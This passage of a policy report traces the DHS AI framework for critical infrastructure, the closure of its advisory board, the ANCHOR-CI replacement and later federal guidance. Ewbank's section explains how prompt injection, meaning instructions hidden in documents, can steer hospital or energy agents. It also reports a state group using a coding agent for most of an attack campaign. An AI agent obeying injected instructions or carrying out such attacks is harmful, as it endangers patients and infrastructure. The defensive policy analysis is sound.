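### Voluntary guidance or minimum requirements?

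The case for voluntary guidance rests partly on the companies' involvement. Mayorkas said industry had been very helpful in keeping the guidelines practical, and people who run data centers know things about them that officials don't. Morrison Foerster sees the companies' participation as a sign that they want safety measures. The firm thinks the recommendations may become an industry standard, either because the government keeps promoting them or because companies adopt them on their own.

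This could work well for large companies with reputations to protect. It is less likely to work for small vendors that skip tests to save money, and their customers need the tests most.

Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, argued for going further in *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, published by HSToday in 2026. Her main concern is AI agents, which take actions on an organization's behalf instead of just answering questions. Hospitals use them to route patients and manage medication, and energy companies use them to manage distribution. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. The agent may carry them out, so the attacker may not need to break into the hospital's network. Staff might not notice, because a harmful agent can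 look much like one that is working normally.

Ewbank also argues that human defenders are too slow. She cites a report by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that in 2025 attackers took under 30 minutes on average to start moving through a network after getting in. Defenders often need days to detect an intrusion and weeks to patch the flaw that allowed it. In a 2025 campaign that Anthropic disclosed, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets, and the agent carried out most of the operation.

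She credits the DHS framework with laying a foundation, but wants DHS and CISA to set mandatory minimum security requirements for agents in critical infrastructure:

- protection against prompt injection
- a documented way for people to override consequential decisions
- a log of every action an agent takes on its own
- isolation, so that a compromised agent can damage only a limited part of the system

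Ewbank would also require operators in the most critical sectors to assess how likely an agent is to be compromised and what the impact would be, which would address the gap GAO found in DHS's risk guidance. The lead agency for each sector would then set standards suited to it, since hospitals and power grids need different ones.

Her evidence shows that attacks are getting faster, but it doesn't show that these particular rules would stop them. Booz Allen also had a commercial interest in the problem, because it was launching a product to counter AI-enabled attacks. Still, most of the requirements are easy to check. An inspector can read an agent's log or watch an engineer override the agent, whereas "meaningful transparency" is harder to verify. Protection against prompt injection is the exception, because a filter that blocks every known attack may miss a new one.

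A short list like this could also coexist with the voluntary framework, which covers much that would be hard to put into law. The bigger obstacle is legal authority. Ewbank says the government could make these changes under existing policy authority, without comprehensive legislation. That seems optimistic, since she also proposes giving the lead agencies explicit authority to assess agents and set standards. CISA mostly offers infrastructure companies advice and free services, and in many sectors Congress would probably have to act before anyone could impose the requirements.

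## What happened to it after the 2025 change of administration?

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and DHS abolished the Board less than seven weeks later. DHS does not appear to have withdrawn or revised the framework itself, but federal agencies have since started other projects on the same subject.

Trump had won the election nine days before Mayorkas released the framework. Mayorkas told reporters that he couldn't speak for the incoming administration but hoped the Board "persists", according to FedScoop. He was more optimistic about the framework, which he said the Board's members had already embraced. He had some reason to be, since companies can follow published advice for as long as they find it useful, even if a new secretary closes the Board with a short notice.

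### The end of the order and the Board

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction that had led DHS to create the Board. The revocation had no direct effect on the framework, which Biden had not requested in the order. It doesn't seem to have dissolved the Board either, because DHS later dismissed the members and then closed the Board.

On the same day as the revocation, acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees with immediate effect, though the committees themselves still formally existed. In a memo quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, Huffman linked the decision to the department's "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first.

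Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, protested the dismissals in a letter to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, on 29 January. He accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because nobody was ready to take over. He asked Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors. He cited the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hack of telecommunications companies. He also pointed out that the law required many of the advisory committees.

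These arguments did little to support the AI Board. Peters listed it in an annex but did not discuss it in the letter, and he gave its legal basis as Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked. Congress had never required the Board, so Noem didn't need a new law to close it.

On 19 February, Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which gave senior White House officials 30 days to identify additional unnecessary government bodies and advisory committees. DHS cited that order in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which ended the Board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. The government published the notice on 13 March, six days after the Board had formally ceased to exist.

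In the notice, DHS said only that the closures were in the department's best interest. Its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, quoted in Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust*, said the aim was to "eliminate redundancies" and reduce waste, but she was defending the closure of another of the eight bodies, the partnership council described below. The eight also included committees on tribal affairs, academic partnerships and data privacy. This looks more like a general cut to advisory bodies than a judgment on the Board's work.

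The revocation was more clearly about AI policy. In a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Developers were free to ignore the framework, so it constrained them little.

### The status of the document

In September 2025, six months after the Board ended, CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page still listed the framework and called it "groundbreaking guidance". This is weak evidence that the new leadership supported it, because most likely nobody had updated the page. It also listed Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier, and directed readers to more AI actions "from the Biden-Harris Administration".

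As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a withdrawal notice, an archiving notice or a second edition of the framework. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* still described it in April 2026. Neither fact shows that DHS still supports the framework, because libraries keep documents that the government no longer promotes, and an agency can let voluntary advice lapse without announcing it. Utilities and developers remain free to use the framework.

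The loss of the Board most affects revisions to the framework. Zupan told WaterISAC's members that DHS intended the framework to be a "living document" that would change as the industry developed. The Board was the obvious body to prompt those changes, since DHS (2024) had included information about emergent risks in the scope of the Board's advice.

DHS could still revise the framework on its own, because the Board had only an advisory role. But the department would need another way to hear from the people who train models, run airlines and defend civil rights, and to win their support for a single text. Without the Board, these people also have no regular opportunity to tell the Secretary that a recommendation is out of date.

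DHS asked developers in 2024 to test models for dangerous autonomous activity, but Ewbank's proposals for securing AI agents came two years later. A second edition of the framework would have been a natural place to consider those proposals, even if DHS had kept them voluntary.

### The partnership council

The March notice also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a much older channel between the government and the companies that run infrastructure. DHS established CIPAC in March 2006, according to its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

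Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* explains how the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) worked. Companies in each sector formed a self-governing sector coordinating council, and the federal, state and local agencies responsible for that sector formed a government coordinating council. The councils shared information about security risks and ways to reduce them. DHS exempted CIPAC from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so a pipeline company could describe a weakness in its controls in private. DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two years in September 2024, then closed it six months later.

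CIPAC would have been useful for carrying out the framework. DHS had asked operators to share data on how their AI performed, and Mayorkas had promised to adapt the recommendations to particular sectors. Many of the people who could do this work already met in the sector councils, under rules that let them speak privately. The information sharing and analysis centers that the framework recommends are a partial substitute, because companies can still use them to warn one another.

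Critics feared that companies would share less information with the government. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, warned at a hearing that vulnerabilities increase when industry stops sharing information. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, was more sympathetic to Noem. He told Axios that CIPAC's structure was fundamentally flawed and that he would welcome a better replacement.

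Hogan Lovells reported that on a 14 March call with CIPAC members, CISA was already outlining a plan to "get the same authorities through some other name". That plan is hard to reconcile with McLaughlin's explanation that the closures were meant to eliminate redundancies.

The critics were at least partly right. A regular call between sectors continued at first, but the oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reported that the closure had effectively frozen many interactions between agencies and infrastructure providers.

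### ANCHOR-CI, the replacement

The replacement took almost 16 months. DHS announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) in a notice dated 1 July 2026, which the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarizes. The notice established the system, although some press reports called it a proposal. Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem by then. According to a source quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, Mullin wanted to repair relations with operators who felt DHS had abandoned them.

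ANCHOR-CI allows for four types of council:

- sector councils, which resemble those under CIPAC
- cross-sector councils, for problems that arise because one kind of infrastructure depends on another
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors
- regional councils, for operators and governments in one area

CISA has more control over these councils than it had over those under CIPAC, where industries chose their own representatives. It now approves the members and can appoint others. FDD thinks this could help the agency assemble the right people quickly when a threat emerges, but wants CISA to publish clear eligibility rules so that companies trust the selection.

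Accounts differ on whether ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. FDD writes that it does, and DHS did exempt the new councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. However, Smart Cities Dive reported that the new system lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. The exemption can keep the public out of a meeting, but it doesn't stop a regulator who is present from acting on what a company admits. Security officials at the health and water sectors' information-sharing centers both raised the missing liability protections as a concern.

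DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for a renewable two-year term. As of July 2026, many details were still missing. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, noted in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the notice left out many provisions in CIPAC's charter, such as governance procedures, ethics requirements and membership lists. She expected them to appear in later bylaws or guidance.

The new system only partly fills the gap left by the AI board. Murray counts AI among the problems that cross sector boundaries, and says cloud providers and data center operators have lacked an obvious place in the sector system. An industry council could give them one. But DHS plans to draw members from infrastructure operators, governments and organizations with direct responsibility for security, which seems to leave no clear place for civil rights groups.

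### Newer guidance and the June 2026 order

On 3 December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published a guide to AI in operational technology, which is the closest substitute for the framework's advice to owners and operators. The National Security Agency, the FBI, and cyber agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them. The guide is meant to address risks such as model drift and safety-process bypasses, in which a system skips a step that protects people or equipment.

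In their guide, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to fit AI into their existing security frameworks, test models continuously and include AI in incident response plans. DHS gave operators similar advice on testing and incident plans in 2024. The guide is only for operators, whereas DHS also assigned separate jobs to cloud companies and civil society. It covers developers mainly as vendors from whom operators should demand information.

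NIST started a more ambitious project on 7 April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note, announced a "profile" for critical infrastructure, a version of NIST's general AI guide adapted to that setting. The profile is primarily for operators, but NIST also wants to help them explain their requirements to developers and vendors. That would address a weakness in the DHS framework, which leaves a utility to work out what to ask of a developer.

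According to the note, those requests could be for an optimization system that degrades gracefully, losing performance gradually in bad conditions and alerting a human supervisor instead of failing suddenly. They could also be for a diagnostic assistant with an "AI bill of materials", a list of its components that can help an auditor trace its recommendations. The profile is also supposed to account for old equipment and limited resources, and to include measurable steps for organizations with little AI expertise.

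Sheh and Stanley do not cite the DHS framework, but they invite suggestions for existing guidance that the profile should align with, so someone could still propose it. The concept note sets no requirements, and a utility that needs advice before NIST finishes the profile will have to get it from other sources.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is mostly addressed to federal agencies and does not cite the DHS framework either. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* identifies the defense of federal systems and critical infrastructure as one of the order's two major provisions. The White House gave DHS, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. Among other things, these were to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

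Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the participation of the National Security Agency and CISA. AI developers and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. This should keep organizations from scanning the same program while other programs go unchecked. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), officials worried that attackers would use powerful AI models to exploit weaknesses in the software behind hospitals, banks and energy networks.

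The order also provides for a separate voluntary arrangement in which AI developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can also help choose which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening infrastructure security. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license.

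These measures mostly concern attacks on software, including attacks that use AI, and have much less to do with AI that fails without an attacker. A clearinghouse for security flaws might never receive a report of the faulty update in the earlier water utility illustration, because no intruder was involved. The DHS framework covers both kinds of problem. It also recommends that developers and governments consider bias and privacy, which the order leaves out.

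### CISA's reduced role and the AI task force

CISA has a role in the December guide, ANCHOR-CI and the June order, but it has fewer staff than before. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. It adds that CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million.

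In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), two former officials disagreed slightly about what CISA could still contribute. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, said the agency should help develop the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity coordinator in the Obama White House, thought it currently lacked "the bench strength" to take part.

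CISA's October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, as Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. CISA does promise in the plan to develop guidance on third-party dependencies, which could eventually help a utility that buys AI from a vendor.

By early November 2026, the White House was also promoting a new AI task force meant to ensure that the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was absent from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. CISA may have had some role behind the scenes, but operators used to dealing with it had no public sign of one.

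On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a gloomy assessment of the wider situation. It says that "few guardrails have emerged" to ensure that people understand and manage AI's most acute risks. This is fair if only binding rules count as guardrails, but DHS, CISA and NIST had all published voluntary advice by then.

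Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also point out that AI and infrastructure now depend on each other, because AI helps manage the power grid and the data centers that run AI need electricity and water. They expect AI to replace some of the workers who could step in when it fails, and argue that safeguards must be in place before infrastructure relies on AI so heavily that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive.
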